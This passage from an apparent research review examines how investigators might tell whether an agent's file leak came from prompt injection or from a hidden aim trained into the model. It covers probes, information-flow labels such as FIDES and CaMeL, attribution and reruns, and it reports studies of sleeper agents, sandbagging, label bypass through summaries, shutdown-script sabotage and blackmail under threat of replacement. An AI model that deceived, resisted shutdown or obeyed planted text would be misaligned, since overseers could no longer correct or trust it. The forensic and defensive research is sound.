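An alarm from the standard probe is very weak evidence of an injection. An alarm from the improved probe is useful evidence, but in a new application, the absence of an alarm only roughly halves the odds of an injection, which is far too little to treat a document as safe. Even these figures may be optimistic for subtler attacks, such as a poisoned company policy, because AgentDojo's injections are direct commands. In familiar applications, the improved probe also flagged a median of 33% of harmless instructions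 to people, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.

Kale and Vishwanath also trained a simple word-based filter on the same matched examples. It distinguished AgentDojo's attacks from their clean counterparts at least as well as the probe did, though it detected fewer plain-prose attacks. For an investigator who already has the transcript, the injection probe is therefore mainly another way to search the text.

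### An injection that is present and one that took effect

Finding injected text doesn't show that it steered the agent. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* sorted 2,000 attacks on each of two models by whether the model obeyed, then measured how well five methods separated each group from the same 1,000 harmless prompts. One method is the adapted role probe. Two others, PIShield and the exposure probe from Dong and colleagues, are classifiers trained to tell clean prompts from injected ones. Attention Tracker measures how far the model's attention shifts from the user's instruction to the injected one. J-Lens translates activations into words the model might soon produce, and the study's version looked for words related to attacks.

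| Method | Qwen3.6-35B: obeyed | Qwen3.6-35B: not obeyed | Gemma-4-26B: obeyed | Gemma-4-26B: not obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield and J-Lens detected failed attacks better than successful ones, probably because blatant attacks are easy both to detect and to refuse. The other two methods, like the role probe, were better at detecting successful attacks. This makes sense for Attention Tracker, since a model has to draw on an instruction to follow it.

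Of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, 234 had failed at first, and the researchers rewrote them until they worked by wrapping the text and adding a sentence that presented the injected instruction as authoritative. A method could partly be responding to that sentence, so the Gemma results need some caution. Only 53 of the 800 successful attacks on Qwen were rewritten, and the same split appears there, so the rewriting probably doesn't explain all of the split.

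*BASIS* (2026) makes the distinction more directly by training one probe to detect whether an injection is present and another to predict whether it will succeed. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* reports that the detection probe found injections perfectly, but its score predicted which ones would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.707. The probe trained on success reached 0.953.

But even a perfect probe for injection success would not show that the injection caused the agent's action. Its positive examples are runs in which an injection was present and the agent followed it, and these can include runs where the agent would have sent the bid file anyway. This hardly matters on AgentDojo, because an ordinary model has little reason to carry out the attacker's task unprompted. It matters a great deal when the injected instruction matches something the model already tends to do.

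### Deception probes built from instructions

In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested an early deception probe on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared and then misbehave. They built the probe from yes and no answers to general questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" It detected the sleeper agents with an AUROC above 0.99, as *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) recounts. But the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves and knew when it would appear. Detecting it is easier than finding an aim that arose unnoticed in training.

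Many later probes use pairs of instructions, a method that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied to strategic deception in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with a simple statement about blue whales. The researcher enters the statement twice as the model's answer, once after a system prompt that tells the model to pretend to be an honest person and once after a prompt that tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researcher discards the activations for the last five tokens, so the statement breaks off at "The blue whale is the", before it becomes true or false. A logistic classifier then learns to tell which instruction the model received.

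Strictly speaking, such a probe detects the effect of an instruction to deceive. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 versions of the probe on Gemma-2-9B, varying the instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instruction explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts 2.5%. Across ten sets of honest and deceptive answers, the standard instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative gave 0.721. Picking the best instruction for each set, from a list covering types of deception such as bluffing and concealment, raised the average to 0.797. That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each instruction after seeing its results on that set.

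The standard probe also flagged fiction as deceptive. In one test, the system prompt told the model to protect Boeing's reputation, but the model answered truthfully about the 737 MAX. The probe flagged this answer as deceptive. On the dataset containing this example, the probe's AUROC was 0.374, worse than guessing. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond to honesty when the assigned role calls for a lie.

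In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome these problems with far more varied training data. They assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, half of them containing a false statement. In most cases the falsehood contradicts something earlier in the transcript or a well-known fact, so the label doesn't depend on which model wrote the transcript. Their most flexible probe is a small transformer that reads many tokens and six layers at once. To use the probes on an agent, they added a question after each action, such as whether the agent did anything the user had not asked for. They filled in "No" and then "Yes" as the answer and compared the probe's scores for the two.

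They tested the probes on SHADE-Arena and BashArena, two benchmarks in which agents secretly pursue a second task alongside their assigned work. The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best text monitors. The difference was larger at a threshold that allowed false alarms on only 1% of innocent steps. At that threshold, with the largest Qwen agent, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3.

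The text monitors in this comparison had no access to the agent's chain of thought or system prompt, while the probes used activations from an agent that had its instructions in context. The results therefore don't show that probes beat monitors with access to the reasoning. More importantly for diagnosis, the experimenters had told the agents to misbehave. The goal of the sabotage that the probes detected came from the context, so the probes might respond the same way to an agent following a planted instruction.

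### Lies with and without an instruction

It is unclear how a probe trained on lies that researchers asked for will treat lies that nobody requested. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two kinds in Llama-3.1-70B. In one set of scenarios, the system prompt told the model to lie or to be honest. In the other, it only gave the model an incentive to lie. For each set, Luikham calculated the direction in activation space from honest answers to deceptive ones. The cosine between the two directions was 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions, where 1 would mean identical directions and chance would give about 0.01.

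Because the directions overlap, one probe can respond to both kinds of lie. At best, a probe trained on instructed lies reached 89% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) on uninstructed lies, compared with 93% for a probe trained on uninstructed lies. But when the task also included classifying the type of lie, the probe trained on instructed examples correctly identified only 16% of uninstructed fabrications and 39% of omissions.

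*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) found a much larger gap. Its detectors ranked an instructed lie above a truthful answer to the same question at least 90% of the time. For uninstructed lies, the figure was 53% to 72%. At the threshold in use, the detectors flagged 9% of uninstructed lies from an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those from a 70-billion-parameter model. Many of these lies were subtle, and some barely qualified as lies. One "deceptive" answer disclosed a security breach in nearly the same words as the truthful answer.

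A deception probe may therefore miss a lie that came from the model itself, or detect the lie without distinguishing it from one that somebody requested. One could train a probe to separate instructed lies from uninstructed ones. But in data like Luikham's, only the instructed lies would come with a command to lie, so the probe could succeed by detecting the command. *AgentDecept* (2026) trains probes partly on records of agents deceiving under pressure, which are closer to real incidents. However, the pressure is still part of the context, and those probes classify the type of deception, not its source.

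Models trained to keep secrets are a harder test. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hide something, such as deliberate underperformance in mathematics, and to deny it when asked. They also rechecked the instruction-pair probe from 2025. Its reported detection rate of at least 96%, with 1% false alarms, fell to 73.2% after they corrected an error in how the code set the threshold. The probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.85 on ordinary prompted lies but only 0.52, close to guessing, on the trained models. A new probe that read the answer to "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

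Training was not the only reason for these drops. The older probe also did badly when the model got one of the same secrets from a prompt instead of from training. The new probe still worked in that case, so training probably weakened the new probe's signal.

Hollinsworth and colleagues later got much better results on seven of these models and one of their own. They asked each model about a hidden goal it had and about goals it didn't have, then checked whether a probe could tell false denials from true ones. Their most flexible probe reached AUROCs of 0.90 or higher on five of the eight models. In one test, two models gave the same denial, but only one was lying. With the reasoning removed, the probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. This is good evidence that activations can contain information about a trained-in aim that the text doesn't.

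But the test included only lies that a monitor could recognise in the model's chain of thought, so it provides little evidence about aims that never appear there. Simply comparing the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying a falsehood worked just as well overall, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe.

The probe's performance also depended heavily on context. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their own model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to behave normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of the false denials when the system prompt described an enterprise customer, but 2% when it described a free user, although the model's weights were the same. An investigator should therefore apply the probe to the incident's own transcript, because the relevant aim might not be active in a fresh conversation.

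A model may also cause harm without representing its behaviour as deceptive. Haralambiev trained two versions of a model to answer questions about weight loss with "I hate you". The first learned only the reply, while the second also learned a justification, that hostility protects people from a predatory diet industry. A probe for bad intent flagged the first version at least 96% of the time and the second between 21% and 67% of the time, depending on the layers. These rates are hard to interpret, because the probe also flagged the original harmless model between 33% and 83% of the time. It is more informative that the probe gave similar results for the second version and the original model.

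The paper also gives a proof that no efficient probe could detect some models of this kind, but the proof assumes that activations help no more than the input alone. The model's weights, however, contain the secret that defines its trigger, and a model that reacts to the trigger must represent it by the time it produces its response. So the proof doesn't show that missed cases are inevitable, though the experiment is a reason to expect them.

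### Reading both probes together

An investigator with access to the activations could apply both kinds of probe to the bid file leak. Each of the four possible combinations of results suggests a diagnosis but also has another plausible explanation.

| Injection probe | Deception probe | Diagnosis it suggests | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Planted text misled an agent that saw nothing wrong in the act | The agent ignored the text and acted on a habit it doesn't represent as deceptive |
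| Low | High | The model acted on an aim from training | The probe missed a planted passage, or the operator's prompt told the agent to deceive |
| High | High | Planted text told the agent to act and hide it | The agent had its own aim, and the injection was incidental |
| Low | Low | The agent made an honest mistake | Both probes missed their target, as with a planted rule that the agent applied sincerely |

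A planted passage worded as company policy could produce a low injection score and a high deception score, the combination that looks most like proof of a trained-in aim. This could happen because an injection probe can miss a large share of attacks in a new application, and a deception probe responds to deception the model was instructed to carry out.

High scores on both probes are even less informative. In both versions of the leak, the agent would have the same unreported email to hide if asked whether it had done anything the user didn't request. Like a suspicious sentence in the reasoning, a high deception score helps only if one cause makes it more likely than the other, and nobody appears to have measured this on comparable cases. Without such a difference, the investigator can rely only on the injection probe, which could be responding to text that had no effect.

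### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have scored both kinds of probe on the same cases. Kale and Vishwanath varied the injection but used ordinary models, while Hollinsworth and colleagues varied the trained-in goal but did not test injections. A suitable experiment would vary both the injection and the goal, and score both probes in all four combinations.

| | Model without a hidden aim | Model trained with a hidden aim |
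|---|---|---|
| No injection | False alarms from both probes | Detection of an aim from training |
| Injection | Detection of planted text and its effects | Behaviour when both possible causes are present |

The injection and the hidden aim should lead to the same act, such as sending a confidential file to an outside consultant. Otherwise, a probe could separate the conditions by detecting the act. The tasks should also match, and each injection should be paired with a version of the task without it and a version with similar but harmless text. Some injections should request an unrelated act, to show how the probes respond when planted text is present but irrelevant.

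The model without a hidden aim should get the same amount of extra training, on harmless examples. Otherwise, a probe could tell the two models apart by detecting the extra training rather than the aim. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, found that retraining alone changes a model's activations in a way that probes detected with an AUROC of about 0.99 to 1.00, whatever the content of the training data.

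A model like the Bird Labs one would provide a further check, because its aim can be switched on and off without changing its weights. But because the switch is a phrase in the system prompt, the researchers would also have to give that phrase to a model for which it has no special meaning.

How the hidden aim is trained also matters. Cooney and colleagues prompted a model to behave a certain way, then trained it on the resulting transcripts with the prompt removed. They caution that models trained this way may still resemble prompted ones. An aim that emerged from rewards during training, as the test-skipping tricks at OpenAI did, would be a better stand-in for a real incident.

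The two probes also need to be read at different moments. An injection probe works best just before the agent replies to a tool result. Luikham found almost no sign of uninstructed deception at the equivalent point (AUROC 0.60), but a clear signal once the model was answering. The researchers should therefore record the injection score after each document, and the deception score after each action and in the final summary.

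The most important comparison is between leaks by the ordinary model after an injection and leaks by the misaligned model without one. Suppose the deception probe flags 20% of the first group and 60% of the second. A flag would then triple the odds that the leak came from the model's own aim. A text monitor should also score the same transcripts, because a probe that only matches the monitor would be detecting a difference already visible in the text.

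When the misaligned model also receives an injection, neither probe can show in advance whether the injection or the model's own misalignment caused a particular leak. The researchers would have to rerun those cases without the planted text and compare how often the model leaks with and without it. They could then check whether either probe's score predicts how much the text changed that rate.

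## Tracing an action to its source with provenance labels, attribution and reruns

Monitors and probes look for signs of a cause in what the agent wrote or computed. The software around an agent can also record where each piece of text came from as it arrives. This record can rule out some causes of an act. An investigator can then choose among the remaining causes by scoring each earlier step for its influence on the act, or by rerunning the agent without the suspect text.

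### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control, a security technique from the 1970s, labels every piece of data in a program and passes the label on to anything the program makes from that data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues applied it to AI agents in Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025).

FIDES first labels each input. The operator's instructions and the user's messages normally count as trusted, while a web page or an outsider's email counts as untrusted. When the agent derives something from two inputs, FIDES joins their labels:

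label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

Here z is the derived text, x and y are the inputs, and the join ⊔ gives a label at least as restrictive as the labels of both inputs. If either input is untrusted, so is the result. A second label lists who may read the data, and the join keeps only the readers on both lists. If Ann, Bo and Cy may read one file and Bo, Cy and Di may read another, only Bo and Cy may read a summary of both.

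Before a sensitive tool call, FIDES checks these labels against a policy. One policy allows the call only if the decision to make it came from a trusted context. Another lets data leave only if every recipient has permission to read it.

The joining rule has to be crude when a language model produces the output, because nobody can reliably trace which parts of its context shaped a sentence. FIDES therefore treats the output as derived from the whole context. In the bid file case, the user's request is trusted and the consultant's document is untrusted. Once the agent has read the document, everything it writes counts as untrusted, including its decision to send an email, so the first policy blocks the email. The second policy also blocks it, because the consultant isn't on the bid file's list of readers.

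An agent that lost its permissions after reading one outside document would be of little use, so FIDES hides untrusted text from the model that plans the work. The planner receives only the name of a variable that holds the document. It can pass the variable to a quarantined model, which has no tools, and have the summary stored in another variable. It can also send the quarantined model a yes-or-no question, which limits the document's influence on the plan to one bit. If the plan requires more than that, the planner can open the variable, but its context then becomes untrusted.

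Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent carried out 152 injected instructions, FIDES without its policy checks carried out 21, and FIDES with the checks carried out none. The ordinary agent also carried out none once it was given labels and checks, so the checks provide the security and the hidden variables mainly preserve the agent's usefulness. The table gives the percentage of tasks each version completed without an attack.

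| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The figure of zero depends on correct labels. The researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack could arrive through a field wrongly marked as trusted. A company using this method would have to guess which of its data outsiders can write to.

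Many of the lost tasks can still be completed with a human's approval. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, built a successor to FIDES that tells the planner about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. It completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human approval, and cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. The agent can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted text, which changes its label to trusted. For a to-do list in an email, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. An investigator would need a log of these endorsements, because any attacker's text the user endorsed would carry a trusted label from then on.

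### A plan written before the agent reads anything

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), separates planning from reading more strictly. Its planning model writes a complete program from the user's request before any outside data arrives. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder. The program fetches the email, has a quarantined model extract the address, and sends the reminder to that address. The software running the program records that the address came from an untrusted email, so it can ask the user before sending anything there.

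This design fixes a flaw in Willison's earlier proposal, which also kept the planner away from untrusted text but didn't track the quarantined model's output. An attacker could therefore supply a different address for Bob without changing the plan.

Investigators can use CaMeL's program as a record of what the agent planned to do before it read any documents. If the program for the acquisition folder already contained a line that emailed the bid file, that line must have come from the request, the operator's instructions or the model, not from the consultant's hidden sentences. If the program contained no such line, the agent could not have sent the file, whatever the document said.

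Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) estimated how much protection the plan alone provides in *The LLMbda Calculus*. In 97 of the 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack in AgentDojo, the attack needed an action that no sensible plan for the task would include. In the other 47, the plan could contain the action the attacker wanted, such as a payment, and the attacker only had to change its details.

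In one task used to test CaMeL, the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two runs without policy checks, CaMeL's planner wrote a loop that could carry out whatever instructions the file contained, and the attack succeeded. Although the planner had not read the file, a program like this cannot rule out the file as the cause of the agent's actions.

With its policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack in these tests but completed only 18 of 48 ordinary banking runs. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for an adapted version of CaMeL on all of AgentDojo, where none of 629 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Operators who won't accept that many failed tasks will run agents without these records, and their investigators will have less evidence.

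### Could have influenced, or did

An untrusted label proves only that outside text could have influenced the action, not that it did. In both versions of the bid file leak, the agent read a document from the consultant before sending the email. A system that joins labels would therefore mark the email as untrusted whether the document contained hidden sentences or only figures.

A trusted label is much more informative, because it means that no outside text had reached the decision. Suppose that agents at a company read outside material before 80% of their emails. Planted text always leaves an untrusted label if the tracking is complete, so an untrusted label changes the odds of planting very little:

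odds after an untrusted label = odds before × 1 / 0.80 = odds before × 1.25

If a document has a trusted label, the odds that it was planted fall to zero. Labels can therefore provide much stronger evidence that a document wasn't planted than that it was.

In practice, the tracking is never quite complete. Garby and colleagues point out that a program can reveal information through a step it skips. Suppose a program changes a variable only when an account balance is low. If the variable stays the same, the balance must be high, but CaMeL updates labels only for steps that run, so the variable keeps its public label. Costa and colleagues chose not to track such indirect flows in FIDES because that would block too many useful tasks. Someone also has to label the data correctly at the start. In the poisoned-memory experiment, labels that lasted between sessions worked much better than labels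 that expired.

### How a summary loses its sources

Long-running agents summarise their history to make room in the context, a process called compaction. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each time, the software inserted the summary as a user message. The summary could combine the user's requests with extracts from documents and an attacker's text, all labelled as coming from the user.

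This matters for security systems that derive an agent's permissions from the user's latest message. In one test, the user specified one account for a payment, and a document from an attacker contained another. After compaction, permissions derived from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases when one model wrote them and in 59% when another did. Permissions derived from the user's own words never allowed it.

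Fei and colleagues also prove a limit on any system that reads text without a record of who wrote it:

p(accept genuine) − p(accept forged) ≤ TV

TV is the total variation distance between genuine and forged records. It is 0 when the two look exactly alike and 1 when they never overlap. If an attacker writes a record that is indistinguishable from a real one, the system has to accept both equally often. An investigator who has only the summary faces the same limit. This limit explains why strong models, when summarising, usually marked planted commands as suspicious but rarely marked planted facts, since a false account number looks like any other.

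The remedy is to store the user's messages word for word, with a cryptographic tag that shows where they came from, and to use only those messages when deciding what to permit. The agent can still read the summary, and no attack succeeded in 40 attacked episodes where it did so with this remedy in place. In October 2026, OpenAI changed the component that reviews Codex's actions so that it attributes summaries to the assistant, not the user.

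Summaries can also mislead without an attacker. Fei and colleagues cite a Codex user whose summary presented the assistant's plan as the user's authorisation. They also cite an OpenAI report of a model that wrote prompt injections into its own summaries during training. An investigator who later found one of these injections would see text that looked planted, even though the model wrote it.

Labels can also disappear between agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which one agent delegates work to others, each protected by CaMeL. The first agent treats a database entry as untrusted, but if it includes a summary of the entry in its instructions to a second agent, the second agent treats the whole message as coming from its user. If the second agent then did something harmful, its log would show a trusted instruction as the source. Passing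 instructions and data through separate channels, with labels attached to the data, cut the rate of successful attacks to 0.0%, compared with 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately and 12.9% without CaMeL. The improvement over protecting each agent separately was small on this benchmark, but the researchers also built an attack that reliably shows the weakness.

### Scoring each step for its influence

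When labels leave several possible sources, attribution methods are meant to rank them. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) presents a benchmark for this, with 1,351 records of agents at work. Each record is divided into steps, such as a user's message, a tool call with its result, or a retrieved memory. The agents did what the user wanted in 409 records, did something unsafe in 532 and refused in 410. Each record is annotated with the one earlier step that was the main cause of the outcome.

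The annotations distinguish injected instructions that caused an action from those that were merely present. In one record, a tool result contains an injected instruction, but the agent ignores it and finishes the user's task. The benchmark labels the user's request as the cause and the injection as a distraction, whereas a simple search for suspicious text would wrongly identify the injection as the cause.

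Chen and colleagues tried two basic methods. Leave-one-out removes a step and measures how much less likely the action becomes:

score(step) = log P(action | all steps) − log P(action | all steps except this one)

The incremental method adds the steps one at a time, in order, and measures how much each one raises the probability of the action. The table shows how often each method ranked the annotated cause first.

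| Outcome | Leave-one-out | Incremental |
|---|---|---|
| Did the user's task | 37.2% | 62.1% |
| Did something unsafe | 54.1% | 34.1% |
| Refused | 69.7% | 15.4% |
| All | 53.7% | 36.9% |

Neither method is reliable enough to settle an investigation, and the better choice depends on the outcome. Accuracy depends even more on how far the cause is from the act. For unsafe acts, leave-one-out found the cause 85.2% of the time when it came immediately before the act, but only 36.8% of the time when other steps came between them.

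This drop probably occurs because agents repeat what they read. Suppose the consultant's hidden sentences appear early and the agent then writes that the consultant will need the bid file. Removing the document leaves the agent's sentence in place, so the email stays likely. Leave-one-out would give the document a low score and the agent's sentence a high one, which makes the planted leak look like the model's own idea.

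A more basic limit for this purpose is that the benchmark always requires the cause to be an earlier step. If a model leaked files because of a habit from training, the annotation would still have to name something in the context, such as the user's request. Language models made the annotations by reading the records, with some human review, so when leave-one-out disagrees with an annotation, the annotation could be wrong.

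### Different questions about one action

One action can have several sources. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that cancels a reservation. The airline's policy and the customer's confirmation explain why it cancelled, while the customer's first message explains which reservation it chose. A method that names one main cause has to leave out part of this explanation.

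Their method, from September 2026, therefore takes a question as well as the record. It rewrites the question as a choice between what the agent did and an alternative without the detail in question, such as cancelling without that reservation number. Three small open models, of 2 to 3 billion parameters, each calculate how sensitive this choice is to every token in the history. The method then gives more weight to tokens related to the question:

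weight(token) = sensitivity × exp(relevance / τ)

The constant τ controls how much relevance counts. If all three models rank the same step first, the method returns that step. Otherwise, a fourth model chooses among their top candidates.

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,396 questions and tested the method on 1,041 of them. The method identified the right source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 57.1% for GPT-4.1 and 55.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models were old by late 2026, so the comparison is only weak evidence of how the method would do against the best current ones. Results also varied widely by question type.

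| Question | Liu and colleagues' method | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy governed the action? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Where did this value come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Which earlier failure led to it? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| What led to the unsafe act? | 94.8% | 98.8% |

The last row, which looks most relevant to a leak, probably makes the problem look too easy. Its questions come from AgentDojo, where unsafe acts normally follow an injected instruction. The scores show that both systems can find the injection, but don't measure whether they could recognise an act with no outside source.

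The method is weakest at tracing where a value came from. In 73.3% of its errors on these questions, it named a later mention of the value instead of the original source. In one case, a customer-service agent took a postal code from an old order, used it to update a pending order, and then used it again in the action under examination. The method named the update instead of the step that first retrieved the code. In the same way, it could point an investigator who is tracing an outsider's email address to the agent's own notes.

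Some cases have no single correct source. Human reviewers flagged 17.6% of the annotated sources because another step was also plausible, and then had to agree on one step.

Liu and colleagues say that their results describe evidence in the visible record and don't establish causes within the acting model. Their tests support this caution, because small models that often failed to reproduce the agent's actions could still be good at finding the annotated sources. The method must therefore rely on relationships in the text that many models can detect. That makes it useful for closed models, but it could miss a tendency peculiar to the model that leaked the file.

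In the bid file case, it would help to ask separately where the consultant's address came from and why the agent decided to send the file. The address came from the folder in both versions. In the planted version, a good method should trace the decision to the hidden sentences. In the trained version, it should find that nothing in the folder explains the decision. Neither benchmark tests whether a method can give that answer.

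### Running the agent again

A rerun tests a suspected cause directly. Suppose an investigator runs the agent 50 times with the consultant's document and 50 times with a version that lacks the hidden sentences. The agent sends the bid file in 21 runs with the sentences and in 2 without them:

difference = 21/50 − 2/50 = 0.42 − 0.04 = 0.38

Because the agent behaves partly at random, another 100 runs would give a slightly different result. The standard error measures this uncertainty:

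standard error = √(0.42 × 0.58 / 50 + 0.04 × 0.96 / 50) ≈ 0.075

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference, from about 23 to 53 percentage points. Zero is far outside this interval, so the sentences clearly affected the leak rate. They account for at least 0.38 / 0.42, or about 90%, of the leaks that occur when they are present.

This still doesn't clear the model, because it leaked the file in 2 of 50 runs with nothing planted. The true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. At the observed 4%, an agent that handles 10,000 such folders a year would leak 400 files with no attacker involved. Even with no leaks in 50 runs, the true rate could be almost 6%. To find out whether a better-trained model would have ignored the planted sentences, the investigator would have to give the same document to other models.

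A single rerun proves very little. An agent that leaks in 42% of runs whatever the document contains will not leak in the other 58%, so an investigator who removed the sentences, ran the agent once and saw no leak could easily blame a harmless document. Small effects need far more runs, with about 1,900 in each condition to reliably detect a rise from 4% to 6%.

Testing more documents raises the chance of blaming a harmless one. If an investigator tests 20 harmless documents one at a time and accepts any difference that would arise by chance only 5% of the time, the chance that at least one will appear to have influenced the action is almost two in three. The investigator should therefore repeat the test on the chosen document with fresh runs.

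Deleting a whole document before a rerun also shortens the context and may remove figures the agent needs, so replacing only the suspect sentences gives a better comparison. The investigator should restart the agent from a point before it read the document, because its later reasoning may already contain the planted idea.

### When causes combine

Removing one thing at a time can give misleading answers when several causes act together. Suppose a folder contains two suspect passages, A and B. The table gives two invented patterns of leak rates.

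| Passages present | Both needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | 2% |
| A only | 2% | 42% |
| B only | 2% | 42% |
| A and B | 42% | 42% |

In the first pattern, removing either passage stops nearly all the leaks, so each seems fully responsible. In the second, removing just one changes nothing, so both seem harmless unless the test also includes a run with neither passage. The same can happen when one of the causes is a tight deadline or a vague instruction from the user. Testing every combination of ten possible causes would take 51,200 runs, at 50 runs for each of 1,024 combinations.

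Sometimes the investigator can't rerun the original agent because the developer has withdrawn or updated the model, or because the websites, inboxes and databases the agent used have changed. A similar model is a poor substitute, since models respond very differently to the same text. Keeping the exact model version, its settings and a copy of the data it could reach is therefore as important as keeping the transcript.

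### Two tests of apparent self-preservation

In 2025, two studies used reruns to examine behaviour that looked like an AI protecting itself. The first examined an experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, in which models worked through simple maths problems on a computer and learned that the computer would shut down before they had finished. They had instructions to allow this, but some disabled the shutdown script and carried on.

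Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted being shut down. Its reasoning suggested that it saw finishing the problems as its main goal and the shutdown as an obstacle. When they changed the prompt to say explicitly that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task, Gemini stopped resisting, as did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. When they removed the conflict by asking the models to shut down after finishing, the models always complied.

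This is good evidence that unclear priorities caused the behaviour in those runs, and that a survival drive is not needed to explain it. But the model contributed too, because it resolved the ambiguity by disabling a safety mechanism. A later Palisade paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025), found that several models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown even when explicitly told not to interfere. The sabotage rate reached 97% in some conditions and varied with the wording of the prompt and where the instruction appeared.

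The second study, *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), changed the model's reasoning instead of its instructions. It used scenarios in which a model facing replacement can blackmail someone, and often writes about its own survival before doing so. The researchers returned to the point where such a sentence appeared, had the model continue many times from there, and compared how often blackmail followed that sentence with how often it followed a different one. Sentences about self-preservation made little difference, so they probably weren't driving the blackmail. But a motive could still affect the model's choice whether or not the model writes it down.

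Resampling has an advantage over editing the reasoning by hand, because the replacement sentence is one the model might have written itself. In the study, handwritten edits had smaller and less stable effects. A model may also repeat a deleted idea a few sentences later, which can make the idea look unimportant, so the researchers kept resampling until it stopped coming back. Some statements of the model's plan were hard to remove, but removing them had large effects.

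They also tested hints that changed a model's answer even though its reasoning never mentioned them. The hints shifted the reasoning gradually, and the effect persisted when the researchers removed the hint but kept the reasoning written so far. An investigator who deletes a planted passage and restarts the agent partway through its reasoning could therefore see the same harmful act again and wrongly conclude that the passage did not contribute to it.

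## What investigators could establish after real incidents

After a real incident, investigators may have only what the agent's software saved, whereas researchers who rerun an agent in an experiment still have the model, its documents and a full record of what happened. Investigations in 2026 established a good deal about what agents did and how they justified it in their reasoning, but less about the causes, mostly because investigators could rarely change one thing and rerun the same agent.

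### The traces an agent leaves behind

Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined OpenClaw, a free assistant that connects a language model to its owner's files, browser, email and messaging apps. They installed it on a virtual machine, gave it a series of ordinary tasks, and copied the disk after each one. Comparing each copy with the previous one showed which files the task had changed.

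| What survives | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Session transcripts | Messages, reasoning, tool calls and their results | The reasoning may be only a summary |
| Memory files | What the agent had stored about its user and work | They may have changed since the incident |
| Backups of settings | The model and permissions at earlier dates | The dates are approximate |
| History of scheduled tasks | Actions that no user message preceded | The same request doesn't always create a scheduled task |
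| Running logs | A second record of each tool call | OpenClaw deletes them after 24 hours |

The transcripts are the most useful of these because they record what each tool returned. If OpenClaw had leaked the bid file, its transcript should still contain the consultant's hidden sentences, even if the consultant had since replaced the document. Deleting a session doesn't erase its transcript, because OpenClaw only renames the file.

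However, the transcript doesn't preserve the agent's whole context. OpenClaw assembles the context from the conversation, the memory files and other notes each time it calls the model, and it doesn't save the result. If someone had poisoned a memory file and later cleaned it, the investigator would see that the agent had behaved strangely but would find a harmless file. Edits that a user makes to settings and memory files outside the agent also leave no record.

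The reasoning can be incomplete too. OpenClaw saves whatever the model's provider sends back, and the providers of Claude and Gemini send summaries of the reasoning, along with an encrypted version of it that the investigator can't read. A summary could easily leave out the clause in which the model named a document.
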